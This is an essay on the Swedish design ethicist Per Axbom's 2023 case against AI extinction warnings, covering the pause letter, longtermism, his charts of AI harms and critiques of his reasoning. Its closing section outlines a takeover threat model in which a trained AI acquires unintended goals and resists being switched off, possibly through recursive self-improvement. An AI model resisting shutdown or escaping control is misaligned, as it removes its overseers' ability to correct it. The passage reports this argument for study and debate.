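# Per Axbom on AI extinction risk and present-day harms

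## Who is Per Axbom, and what dispute did he enter?

Per Axbom is a Swedish designer, writer and adviser on digital ethics. In 2023 he argued that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) distract from harm that AI systems already cause. He wrote in *Why that open letter urging an AI development pause is problematic* that time is better spent on that harm "than any harm that might happen". In *The Elements of AI Ethics*, a chart with commentary from the same year, he called extinction by AI an imagined harm without evidence and counted spreading the story as a harm in itself.

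### Design work and the 2021 chart

Axbom came to AI from web design and is not an AI researcher. He was born in Liberia and grew up in Saudi Arabia and Tanzania. He studied communication science and has worked with digital services since the mid-1990s. He says he has spent many years working for the health care industry, and he teaches a course called Ethics in design at the Swedish vocational college Nackademin. He usually asks whom a product hurts and who should be held responsible.

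Axbom had this interest before the dispute over extinction. In April 2022 he compiled *Noteworthy by Per Axbom*, a list of seventeen pieces of his own work, none of which concerns human extinction. It includes his first English-language talk on design ethics, from May 2016, and another on what designers can learn from medical ethics. It also includes a warning that Apple's tracking device could endanger people at risk of domestic abuse, and a post on child labour in Congolese mines that supply materials for phone and laptop batteries.

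Axbom's short handbook *Digital compassion* (2019), translated from Swedish, is based on the idea that whatever solves problems can also create them. In presenting the book, he complains that organisations prefer to argue that their intentions are good rather than acknowledge the damage they contribute to, and that this damage is most visible among people who are already vulnerable or overlooked.

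Axbom had also come across worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, well before 2023. In a Twitter thread that seems to date from January 2018, he recommended an essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang as "compulsory reading" and described it as mostly about unchecked corporations. He then quoted a passage in which Chiang finds it ironic that people want to make a future superintelligence "friendly" when society has failed to teach corporations any ethics. Recommending an essay is weaker evidence of his views than making the argument himself, but the thread suggests that Axbom was already inclined to see runaway AI as less pressing than the conduct of the companies that build AI.

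Axbom set out his approach most fully in a chart, The Elements of Digital Ethics, version 1.0 of which is dated 1 March 2021. He defines digital ethics as applied ethics in which organisations and professionals try to eliminate or reduce harm from their own digital products and services. The current chart has 32 elements in six sections: organisation, machine, society, human, supervision and environment. They range from the abuse of biometric data to the strain on low-paid workers who filter violent material out of online platforms. He writes beside the chart, "I am not an opponent of digital", and his aim is to make people choose more carefully.

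Three of the elements bear on what he wrote about AI in 2023. Under "algorithmic injustice" he argues that nothing people build is neutral, because makers' values and prejudices pass into automated decisions, which then apply the prejudice more efficiently and to more people. Under "unaccountability" he writes that few mechanisms hold the creators of digital products responsible for harm, and that machines make "perfect scapegoats". In 2023 he named makers' habit of shifting blame onto the product "accountability projection", a term he still used in Axbom (2025). The third element, "invisible decision-making", concerns algorithms too complex or too secret for people to follow. Axbom originally described these algorithms as progressing autonomously, but on 1 May 2022 he reported that he had removed this description because it could mislead readers about accountability. That was almost a year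 before the public argument over extinction, and he later objected to other people's language about self-directed machines for much the same reason.

The chart is a teaching aid. Axbom suggests that each group in a workshop pick three or four elements from different sections and look for harms the combination suggests. Unaccountability, the attention economy and two others might, for example, lead to a discussion of addiction and lost sleep. Teachers have used the chart too. *Elements of Digital Ethics by Per Axbom (Ed Tech Ethics Part 3)*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, applies it to educational technology. Axbom turned the chart into a free deck of cards on its fifth anniversary, and his card site now also has decks on AI ethics and on the harms of the AI ecosystem. The chart seems well made as a prompt for discussion, but it doesn't estimate how likely or how large any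 of the harms are. It therefore offers no method for weighing a common, moderate harm against an unlikely, enormous one, and anyone who wants to rank present damage against extinction needs such a method.

### The 2022 talk on AI and human rights

Axbom's fullest statement on AI before the extinction debate is a lecture he gave on 20 January 2022, ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lecture opened a series at the Raoul Wallenberg Institute, a human rights institute in Lund, Sweden. The transcript, *What does AI have to do with Human Rights*, begins with a story from Mozambique, where Axbom, at nineteen, met a maize farmer named Peter. The United States was sending surplus maize there as aid, and Peter could not build a business selling maize that people could get for free. Axbom told the audience that he has distrusted grand promises to improve other people's lives ever since,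 because they often come from people who have never spoken to those they mean to help.

He then argued that new information technology tends to carry old inequalities forward. The printing press spread Western languages and thinking, and the internet did something similar, with 98% of web pages in twelve languages. AI systems learn from this same material. His main business example was an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to prefer men because it was trained on ten years of job applications, most of them from men. Amazon tried neutralising terms such as "women's chess club captain", but couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate against women in other ways, and scrapped it.

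A second example came from Google, whose photo software filed a picture of two Black people under "gorillas" in 2015. The company responded by blocking searches for that word and a few related ones. Five years later another Google system, Vision AI, labelled a thermometer as a gun when it was held in a dark-skinned hand. Testers cropped the picture to the hand and the thermometer to rule out other details, and when they edited the hand to look white, the gun label disappeared. The test ties this error to skin colour, because little else in the picture had changed, but one image cannot show how often such errors occur.

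Axbom then turned from bias to blame. He had worked on responsibility for a system that assists therapists, and he observed that when a design error in such a system hurts a patient, the therapist will most likely take the blame, while the owners, the engineers, the suppliers of data and the officials who bought the system will probably escape it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in the therapist's position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, as part of a car absorbs a crash, and protects the reputation of the technology.

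One passage in the talk comes close to his later position. He called it a "dangerous fallacy" to expect killer robots to look like monstrous machines, when they already exist as web forms that automatically decide whether people qualify for financial assistance. The line is rhetoric rather than a finding, since he cited no deaths from such forms, and he did not discuss extinction anywhere in the talk. But he shifted attention from an imagined, frightening machine to an administrative system already in use, as he would again in 2023.

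Axbom's main complaint in the talk was about power. He said about three million AI engineers can build machines that may decide who gets a job or financial aid and whom the courts trust. He mistakenly gave their share of the world's population as 0.0004%. Three million out of nearly eight billion is about 0.04%, the figure in his 2023 chart. That is still tiny, but the number of engineers is a rough measure of power, because most engineers build what their employers ask for, and in Axbom's own example of the therapy system, owners, suppliers and buyers make decisions too. Axbom is still right that a small and mostly wealthy part of humanity makes systems that shape lives elsewhere, and that the people affected have little say.

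None of this made him an opponent of the technology. "I believe in AI", he said near the end, adding that he was "not interested in stopping progress" and wanted people to reconsider how they define progress and who benefits from it. Axbom posted the passage again in August 2023, after the year's two big public warnings about AI, so he evidently still stood by it. It fits a little awkwardly with his proposal that people first agree on what a more equal and peaceful world means and only then discuss how AI can help, because companies would have to move much more slowly to follow that order.

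Axbom also published a reading list with the talk. It includes an essay from the magazine *Noema* that condemns debate about rights for robots while AI harms vulnerable people. He later made the same kind of complaint about extinction. After a question from the audience, he added a list of noteworthy organisations. Most of them study bias, rights and accountability, but the list also includes the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. He gave no opinion of its work and, at that point at least, saw no need to separate the two kinds of organisation.

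### AI ethics, AI safety and the letters of 2023

The two kinds of organisation belong to two fields, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics deals mainly with the harms and injustices of AI systems now in use, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and energy consumption. AI safety deals mainly with preventing severe harm from highly capable AI, including the loss of human control over it. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the difference "mostly one of emphasis", since both fields study how AI affects society and how to make the outcome good. Axbom's subjects place him in AI ethics. Häggström openly writes from the AI safety side, where he has made most of his intellectual contributions, and in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026) he argues for restraining AI development.

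He distinguishes AI safety mainly by its concern with existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. With AI, the fear is that a system whose goals conflict with human welfare will become capable enough to take control from people.

Many who work on this come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. One offshoot is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. This view leads readily to concern about existential risk. The people who could live in the future vastly outnumber those alive today, so much of the value of an action now may lie in its effect on them, and extinction would prevent all of those lives.

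Axbom's criticism of the extinction warnings relies heavily on linking them to longtermism, but a person can fear extinction from AI without being a longtermist. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but he has become less keen to use it in public because it is simpler to tell people that they and their families could die within years. He would also like people to stop calling AI ethics "near-term" and AI safety "long-term". In 2020, the most respected forecast, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away; by 2024, many estimates were under ten years. If the shorter estimates are roughly right, the harm that Axbom says "might happen" could affect the same people who are being harmed now.

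People who work on present harms can also take the larger risk seriously. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that also appears on Axbom's 2022 list, studies automated decisions that affect people now. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*, written for the group, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to the outsized attention that ideas such as superintelligence receive while existing models already need governing. Their position is milder than Axbom's, and he has not adopted it.

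Relations between the fields are worse than their difference in emphasis would suggest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in 2022 that the two communities despise each other like the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström attributes the hostility mainly to competition, real or perceived, for attention and money. He expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but found, from his own reading and conversations rather than a systematic count, that such calls come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The other side does rank the problems, however. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, considers replacement by a smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but insists that those need urgent attention too.

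Two public appeals brought the dispute to a wide audience in 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Critics soon accused the institute of putting imagined apocalypse ahead of more immediate concerns, as Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and Axbom joined them with a long post. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Three days later Axbom (2023) released his chart of AI harms as an answer to "a misleading narrative of doom".

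## Why did he reject the 2023 letter calling for a pause?

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a public, verifiable pause by every major developer, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research. It did not want to stop all AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed when newspapers reported on the letter on 29 March, and the count later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed, as did Elon Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Häggström.

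Axbom's post against the letter is undated, but he probably published it between 29 and 31 March 2023. It links to an essay, *PR as open letter*, whose web address, as shared on a mailing list by Oomen (2023), contains the date 29 March. On 31 March Axbom (2023) urged his followers to read a "just-published" statement by critics of the letter. That statement would have helped his case, but his post against the letter doesn't mention it. He therefore probably wrote the post within days of the first news reports, and before the institute published its detailed policy recommendations on 12 April.

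His first objection was that the letter "could be seen as" ethicswashing, a show of ethical concern without substance. Powerful people could sign it and, if the pause failed, point to their signatures as proof of good intentions. The pause did fail. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. That is consistent with Axbom's suspicion, but equally consistent with an ordinary awareness campaign. Companies also tend to use ethicswashing to avoid regulation, whereas this letter asked for regulators and a moratorium. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, the firms with the most to gain from a show of concern, had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter.

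### The host and three charges against longtermism

Axbom complained that journalists had not checked who hosted the letter. He placed the institute in a network of "billionaire-driven technocrat fellowships" that promote longtermism. The institute does have ties to wealth, since its founders include Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Reuters described the Musk Foundation as a major donor. But the host's philosophy is weak evidence of why other people signed. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, both signed, and their work is closer to Axbom's than to Tegmark's.

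He then made three charges against longtermists: that they put people in the far future ahead of people alive now, that they think saving lives in rich countries is more important than saving lives in poor ones, and that they play down climate change because it doesn't threaten all of humanity. Axbom wrote that representatives of the philosophy "have been shown" to hold these views, but he cited no text for any of them. The reasons he put in quotation marks, such as "they contribute more", read like his own paraphrases. His reading list does include two 2021 essays by the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, in the magazines *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*, and Torres cites sources there that closely match the charges.

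The source for the first charge is *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They argued that people comparing two actions can often begin by ignoring all effects in the first hundred or even thousand years. That puts the future first, so Axbom's summary is fair to this strong version of the view. Longtermists reply that they give every life equal weight, whenever a person lives, and that future people count for more only because of their numbers. Many longtermists hold only the weaker view that the long run is one key priority among several.

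The second charge goes back to the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. He suggested that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more and so do more to shape the future. Axbom left out "other things being equal", which matters because saving a life costs much less in a poor country. That is why effective altruists have sent so much money to poor countries. Even a hostile essay in Radical Philosophy (2023) notes that the movement originally focused on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. Beckstead was also writing about knock-on effects and did not claim that a rich person's life is worth more in itself. Still, anyone who ranks lives by their knock-on effects will tend to rank the rich higher, and critics can object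 to that even when Beckstead is quoted in full.

Torres cites Tallinn, who told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. Longtermists reply that a danger can fall short of extinction and still be terrible, and MacAskill has argued for more investment in clean energy on longtermist grounds. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute itself joined The Elders, a group of former political leaders, in an open letter on existential threats that lists the climate crisis first. So Axbom's wording, that climate change "can be toned down", is too strong. But people who think climate change is a hundred times less likely than AI to cause an existential catastrophe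 will probably spend less on it, which seems to be his concern.

Axbom also quoted the journalist Rebecca Ackerman, who wrote that philosophers and philanthropists have long accused effective altruism of "white Western saviorism" and of avoiding structural problems in favour of abstract mathematics. The complaint resembles the lesson Axbom drew from the maize farmer in Mozambique. It is a reason to distrust the institute's priorities, but it has little bearing on whether a pause would have been good policy, since someone who rejects longtermism entirely could still want a pause.

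### Current harms in the letter and in Axbom's list

Axbom's main complaint was that people who claimed to care about human wellbeing had written almost nothing about the harm AI was already doing. He listed nine kinds of harm, including data breaches, biased training data, the exploitation of workers in Kenya who filter harmful content, the energy large models use, scams and malware, the disruption of art and education, and the exclusion of people whose languages the models barely cover.

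The letter's text partly supports him. It doesn't mention bias, exploited workers, privacy or energy use. It does ask whether machines should be allowed to fill information channels with "propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all jobs. It also calls for institutions to deal with disruption to democracy, and the liability it proposes could cover harm from systems already on sale. But it presents propaganda and job loss as choices still to come, in questions that begin "Should we", when some people were arguably already living with both. It comes closest to Axbom's list in the endnotes, which cite a survey of the ethical and social risks of language models. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who used to oversee ethical AI work at Google, made the same complaint more sharply, telling Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have".

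The institute did address the subject later, in an October 2023 joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth organisation. That letter asked for three American policies against both present harms and emerging threats. Such a text would have been compatible with the pause letter in March, which supports Axbom's view that the authors missed an obvious opportunity.

However, his own list also includes reasonable worries that are mostly about the future. He listed the danger that people will use AI to invent chemical weapons, and linked to a news story headlined "AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours". The story was about a computer exercise in which researchers reversed the goal of drug-discovery software to see what it would propose. They made none of the substances. He also predicted that the capture of biometric data "will severely impact human free will".

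This is awkward for his rule that time is better spent on harm already happening than on harm that might happen. If he applied the rule strictly, he would have to remove chemical weapons from his list. If he keeps them because the ability exists and the damage could be enormous, his reasoning is much like the letter's. He could answer that misuse by people is far more likely than a machine taking control, but that would be an argument about probability, and he doesn't make it in the post.

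### Sentience and the "Stochastic Parrots" citation

Axbom objected that the letter was "boosting the idea of sentience", the capacity to feel or have experiences. He was responding to its question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The letter doesn't use the words "sentient" or "conscious", and outsmarting someone is a matter of capability. A chess program beats its opponent without feeling anything, and a system could in principle deceive people or take control of computers without any inner life. The fear of losing control depends on what a system can do and is disposed to do, so evidence that AI feels nothing would not weaken it.

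Many people confuse the two. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Andrew Paul wrote that some of the letter's backers believe researchers are close to creating "dangerous, sentient AI systems", but he quoted none of them saying so. Still, his article lends some support to a milder version of Axbom's complaint. The letter refers to "digital minds", and a reader can easily take that phrase as more than a claim about performance.

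The same confusion affects Axbom's best-documented objection, which concerns a citation. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and the first work cited in support is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). *Stochastic Parrots* is about the dangers of ever larger language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Its recommendations include weighing environmental and financial costs first, documenting training data carefully, and looking for research directions that don't depend on larger models. Timnit Gebru, a co-author, protested in a post Axbom quotes that one of the paper's main points is that claims of "human-competitive intelligence" are themselves among the biggest harms of such models.

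Gebru was right that the paper is poor support for the sentence. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does identify serious risks in large language models, but those risks don't depend on the models rivaling human intelligence. Axbom went further and said the letter's writers "completely misrepresent" the study, which is harder to defend. The letter cites twelve works together for a broad claim about risk and attributes no particular finding to this one. He also stressed that it was the "very first" citation, but the list is alphabetical, which puts Bender first. The two texts also overlap a little, since both favor stepping back from a race to ever larger models.

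More importantly, Axbom changed Gebru's objection when he repeated it. She had objected to claims about intelligence, which he called "sentience claims" in his next paragraph. He had some reason to connect the two. *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), published that same month by Gebru's organisation, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), counts an engineer's claim that chatbots are sentient among the harms that followed the paper. The paper's listed authors also made the connection in the statement that Axbom recommended on 31 March, arguing that language which inflates what systems can do, and describes them as if they were human, leads people to imagine "a sentient being behind the synthetic media" and to blame the product instead of its builders. Their argument is better than Axbom's because it is about how readers respond, and so doesn't require the letter's authors to have asserted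 sentience.

The statement was also more generous to the letter than Axbom's post was. Its authors, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, and said they had proposed some of them in 2021. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. Axbom did not discuss the letter's recommendations on liability, auditing or watermarks, though all three would serve his aim of holding makers responsible.

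### Six months, and who gets to decide

Axbom called the length of the pause a red herring. He wrote that six months is "rarely enough to turn anything around" in information technology, and asked what anyone could realistically correct in that time. He also wondered who would verify that nobody was training a stronger model. Mitchell raised a related problem, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4".

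The letter called for a pause of "at least 6 months", so six months was a minimum. In a newsletter, the Future of Life Institute explained that the time would allow people to devise new governance institutions, monitor hardware better, build the capacity to audit systems and design safety standards. Six months is long enough to begin such work but hardly long enough to finish protocols that make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and the letter named no condition for ending the pause. Axbom therefore had a point. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) sets no fixed period and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and strong public support for it.

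Axbom's last objection was that the letter gave no voice to people whom AI already harms. "Ethics requires that we involve people who are harmed", he wrote, and he argued that the authors had settled the terms in advance without asking anyone else. He also disliked their use of "we". In his account, a small "They" builds AI, and people who suffer from biased systems may not recognise themselves in a "we" that looks forward to enjoying an "AI summer".

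Axbom was right that the letter leaves out affected groups. It assigns roles to laboratories, independent experts, policymakers and governments, but none to the people affected. Yet the letter reflects more of his concern about power than he acknowledged. It says that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a line he doesn't quote. The disagreement is about who should decide instead. Axbom argues that those at risk must take part, which would apply to a pause as much as to any other AI policy.

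### His guesses about motives

The evidence is much thinner for the post's claims about what the letter's authors and the rich men behind AI privately want. Axbom supposed that the authors might be truly afraid, because for the first time they imagined AI abusing them as it already abuses millions of others. This would explain why they left out harms that don't affect them. By the end of the post he was more certain. He claimed that "technocrat billionaires" build the thing they fear because they expect to escape the abuse if they can claim to be its master, and wrote, "This is what they mean with the word 'loyal'".

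The letter lists eight adjectives for what today's systems should become, including "accurate" and "safe". The last is "loyal", and the letter doesn't specify to whom. Axbom infers too much from this one word. There was better evidence for suspecting one signatory, Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month. But most of the prominent signatories were academics with no such company to protect.

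Some people who backed the letter have given their reasons. Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist, told Murray that he doubted a worldwide pause was possible but found the letter useful for raising awareness. Watson, in *Statement on the Open Letter on AI*, pointed to treaties on nuclear tests, the ozone layer and acid rain as signs that governments might manage something similar for AI. A commenter who had seen the campaign from inside wrote, under Zvi's *On the FLI Open Letter*, that one hope was to make it widely known how many people feared what would follow GPT-4. These three may not have given their real reasons, and they can't represent thirty thousand people, but their accounts are better evidence than an inference from an adjective. Axbom's objections to the text don't depend on his guesses about motives, since the letter omits bias and exploited workers.

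### How near he stands to Gebru, Bender and Torres

Axbom took the citation dispute from Gebru, and like her he insists that responsibility lies with a system's builders, which he had argued for years. But they criticise longtermism on different grounds. The statement she signed with the paper's other listed authors links the Future of Life Institute to a vision in which people become "radically enhanced posthumans", colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Axbom quoted this on 31 March. In his own post, he objected to which people longtermists prioritise and did not mention posthumans or space.

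Axbom also drew on Emily Bender, a linguist and another of the paper's authors, who argued that several of the letter's citations fit its claims badly. Her disagreement with the letter is more technical than his. Popular Science reported that she agreed laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" but denied that anyone had developed a "digital mind" or was developing one. Axbom called claims of sentience unsubstantiated and took no position in the post on how capable future systems could become. Bender still held her view in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

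Torres is the most likely source of the three charges against longtermists, though Axbom doesn't name Torres in the body of his post. Torres also traces the letter to longtermists' earlier promotion of human-level AI as a saviour. In this account, billionaires believed them and funded companies to build it, and the longtermists then became alarmed by the speed of progress. Axbom also noticed that people were building what they say they fear, but he attributed this to a wish for mastery. Torres's explanation is easier to check because historians can trace who funded whom and when.

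Gebru and Torres also argue that longtermism has roots in eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They use the label TESCREAL for a group of ideologies they consider closely related: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They set out the case at length in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. Part of their case is that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of the British Eugenics Society. This lineage is worth knowing, but it doesn't establish what longtermists now believe. The pause letter lists eugenics in a note among the technologies that society has halted.

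Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), published in a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan argued that the label turns groups with different and often conflicting views into a single movement, and that Torres takes philosophers' thought experiments out of context. The second complaint is partly right about how critics use Beckstead's sentence, which Axbom retells without its qualification. Axbom's post uses neither the label nor the argument about eugenics, so most of Brennan's criticism doesn't apply to him. But he writes about the institute, the letter's authors, longtermists and "technocrat billionaires" as if they all wanted the same thing.

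## Why does he call extinction by AI an imagined harm?

Axbom calls extinction by AI an imagined harm mainly because it has not happened. He also believes that present AI systems don't think and that people control what they build. Most of this reasoning is in a March 2023 essay on AI hype, and he turned it into a chart, The Elements of AI Ethics, that June.

### The March 2023 essay

In *AI responsibility in a hyped-up world*, Axbom (2023) wrote that what people call AI is "still very far from something that 'thinks' on its own". He argued that it is no surprise these tools give answers that look human, since companies build them to do so and they draw on huge amounts of human writing. Axbom (2023) announced a podcast version of the essay on 23 March, several days before newspapers reported on the pause letter, so he probably did not form these views in reply to it.

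Much of the essay is about design. Someone at Microsoft decided that the company's Bing chatbot should use emojis in its replies. OpenAI let ChatGPT answer confidently whether or not it was right, and beg forgiveness when a user caught a mistake. Axbom insisted that the companies chose this behavior, writing, "It's not ChatGPT that is remorseful". He thought it led people to believe a product has a mind and to forget to ask who is responsible for it.

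In his main example, from December 2021, a ten-year-old girl in Colorado asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. Alexa suggested pushing a plug halfway into a socket and holding a coin against a live pin. Her mother, sitting beside her, shouted no. Alexa had found the idea through a web search, with no safety check, and Amazon only promised a fix. Axbom compared this with IKEA, which recalls soft toys whose eyes might choke a child, and with carmakers that recall cars over a few loose screws, often before anyone gets hurt.

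This is hard to fault as an argument about responsibility. But the same example shows that a system can be dangerous without thinking. Alexa understood nothing and still gave advice that could have killed a child. So the fact that current tools don't think doesn't show that a far more capable tool would be safe.

In the essay, Axbom left open whether machines will ever match people. He asked readers to imagine researchers replicating human intelligence "sometime in the distant future", and found it embarrassing that companies could sell the products of 2023 as AI. He suggested calling them SALAMI instead, short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences, because it sounds absurd to ask whether a salami will develop a self superior to humankind's. So his disagreement with those who fear extinction was at least partly about timing. Yet he also mocked experts who,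 eight years earlier, had promised fleets of self-driving cars within two years, and wrote that nobody can predict the future with certainty. He was right, but the same uncertainty applies to a forecast that dangerous AI is far away.

### Eighteen real harms and an imagined one

Axbom published the chart on 2 June 2023 and a second version on 22 June. It has eighteen elements in the six sections he had used in 2021. He uses "deception by design" to cover the false appearance of thought or remorse that he had described in March. His entry on "acceleration of fraud & deepfakes" links to the story of Jennifer DeStefano, who answered a phone call from what sounded like her sobbing daughter and believes that scammers had cloned the girl's voice. He later added to "carbon costs" an estimate that making 1,000 images with a powerful AI model emits roughly as much carbon dioxide as driving 4.1 miles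 in an average petrol car. Axbom doesn't rank these three harms. All are real, though the emissions are small unless people make images in enormous numbers.

In the chart, Axbom labels "It will kill us all!" an "Imagined Harm" and the other eighteen harms "Real harm that is actually happening". In the captions, he accuses "bad actors" of hoping to draw attention away from the real harms and says they "want regulators, media and YOU to focus on" the imagined one. He writes in the commentary that the extinction story has "no evidence to back it up" and that pushing it is "a harm in itself".

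Axbom therefore counts the warning as one of the eighteen real harms, under the name "fearmongering sentience claims". The name is misleading, because the claims he describes are that AI will take over the world and make people expendable, and whether that happens depends on what a system can do, not on whether it feels anything. The captions are also harsher than his post on the pause letter, because they don't allow for someone who gives the warning sincerely, while in the post he had accepted that the letter's authors might be truly afraid.

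### The four effects of the warnings

Axbom lists four effects of claims about extinction by AI. The first is that they draw attention away from real harms. Researchers can check this by looking at news coverage, funding and legislation, but he gives no figures.

He then argues that people trust the systems' output more when they hear the systems described as "all-powerful beings". This is plausible, since someone who believes that a machine could outwit humanity may also believe the legal cases it cites. Axbom mentions a lawyer who submitted cases that ChatGPT had made up, but he doesn't connect that lawyer with fear of extinction, and he cites no study of the effect. Warnings of extinction could also make people trust the output less, since those who give them usually add that developers can't reliably control their systems, which is a good reason to check the output.

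Axbom argues that the claims also help shift blame onto machines, which he calls accountability projection, borrowing "projection" from psychology. In his account, makers who want to be free of guilt project their own weakness onto the tool, as if they had no control over what they were making. He asks readers to imagine a washing machine that shrinks all their clothes, and a manufacturer who escapes responsibility by claiming that it has a "mind of its own". He sees no reason to accept this excuse from an AI company when nobody would accept it from an appliance company.

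Axbom acknowledges that the idea is close to "moral outsourcing", a term from the AI accountability researcher Rumman Chowdhury. In *If a hammer was like AI* (2023), the text for a satirical poster, he says his own term emphasises that companies push responsibility onto the product as well as avoiding it themselves. He also attacks the opposite excuse, that AI is "just a tool" and only its user can be at fault. He agrees that AI can be a tool, but says people add "just" to shed accountability. This is a good observation, and it means makers would still have an excuse if all talk of an AI takeover stopped.

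An extinction warning may not excuse anybody. If a manufacturer warned that its washing machines might burn down the house and sold them anyway, most people would blame it more, because it had foreseen the danger. Axbom's charge applies better to vague talk of machines with minds than to a company's warning about its own product.

The last effect he describes is that the "doomsayers" gain power, because they appear to be the only people who can save everyone and can then tell lawmakers how to regulate. There is some evidence for this. In *AI going rogue*, a critical review of the assumptions behind existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech to the European Parliament, and that in October 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice for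 AI.

So the warning brought influence, though Bengio is a university researcher and the code is meant to restrain companies. Fortune (2026) also reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Established firms may still welcome rules that burden newcomers. Axbom is right to be suspicious of chief executives who offer to write those rules, but that suspicion doesn't fit everyone who gives the warning.

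### His response to the extinction statement

The signatories of the extinction statement placed the risk from AI alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and Bengio, as well as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the kind of "biggest names in the industry" that Axbom complains about. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says it is also "crucial" to address the damage that AI already does, though the sentence people signed doesn't mention that damage.

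Axbom seems never to have commented on the statement by name. His 2 June post about a "misleading narrative of doom" was probably aimed at it, given the timing, but he could have meant the whole spring's news. On the chart's page he also links to an article, with "publicity stunt" in its headline, about criticism of the statement by Sandra Wachter, an expert on data ethics, who called the threat "science fiction fantasy". She put the likelihood of a "Terminator scenario" at "close to zero", according to Benzinga's *AI Terminator-Style Threat-To-Humanity Warning Labeled As Dramatic Publicity Stunt For Funding*. Axbom's link shows sympathy with her criticism, but he gives no estimate of his own.

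Everything he is known to have written about extinction dates from 2023. The last dated change to the chart's page, from December of that year, concerns carbon emissions. He is not known to have confirmed or revised his view in writing from 2024 to 2026, so treating what he wrote in 2023 as his answer to later evidence would be unfair.

### Is there "no evidence"?

Nobody can observe human extinction in advance, so the evidence has to concern the steps that might lead to it. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and a co-author, 2026) reduces the argument for extinction risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity could survive in four ways, and a sceptic needs only one of them to be dependable. Scientific obstacles might keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. If very powerful systems are built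 anyway, their goals might not lead them to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

The usual argument that powerful AI would be deadly begins with how it is made. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out every rule, so a system can end up with goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to resist control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes how this could happen too quickly to contain if AI helps build stronger versions of itself before people can understand them, a process called recursive self-improvement.

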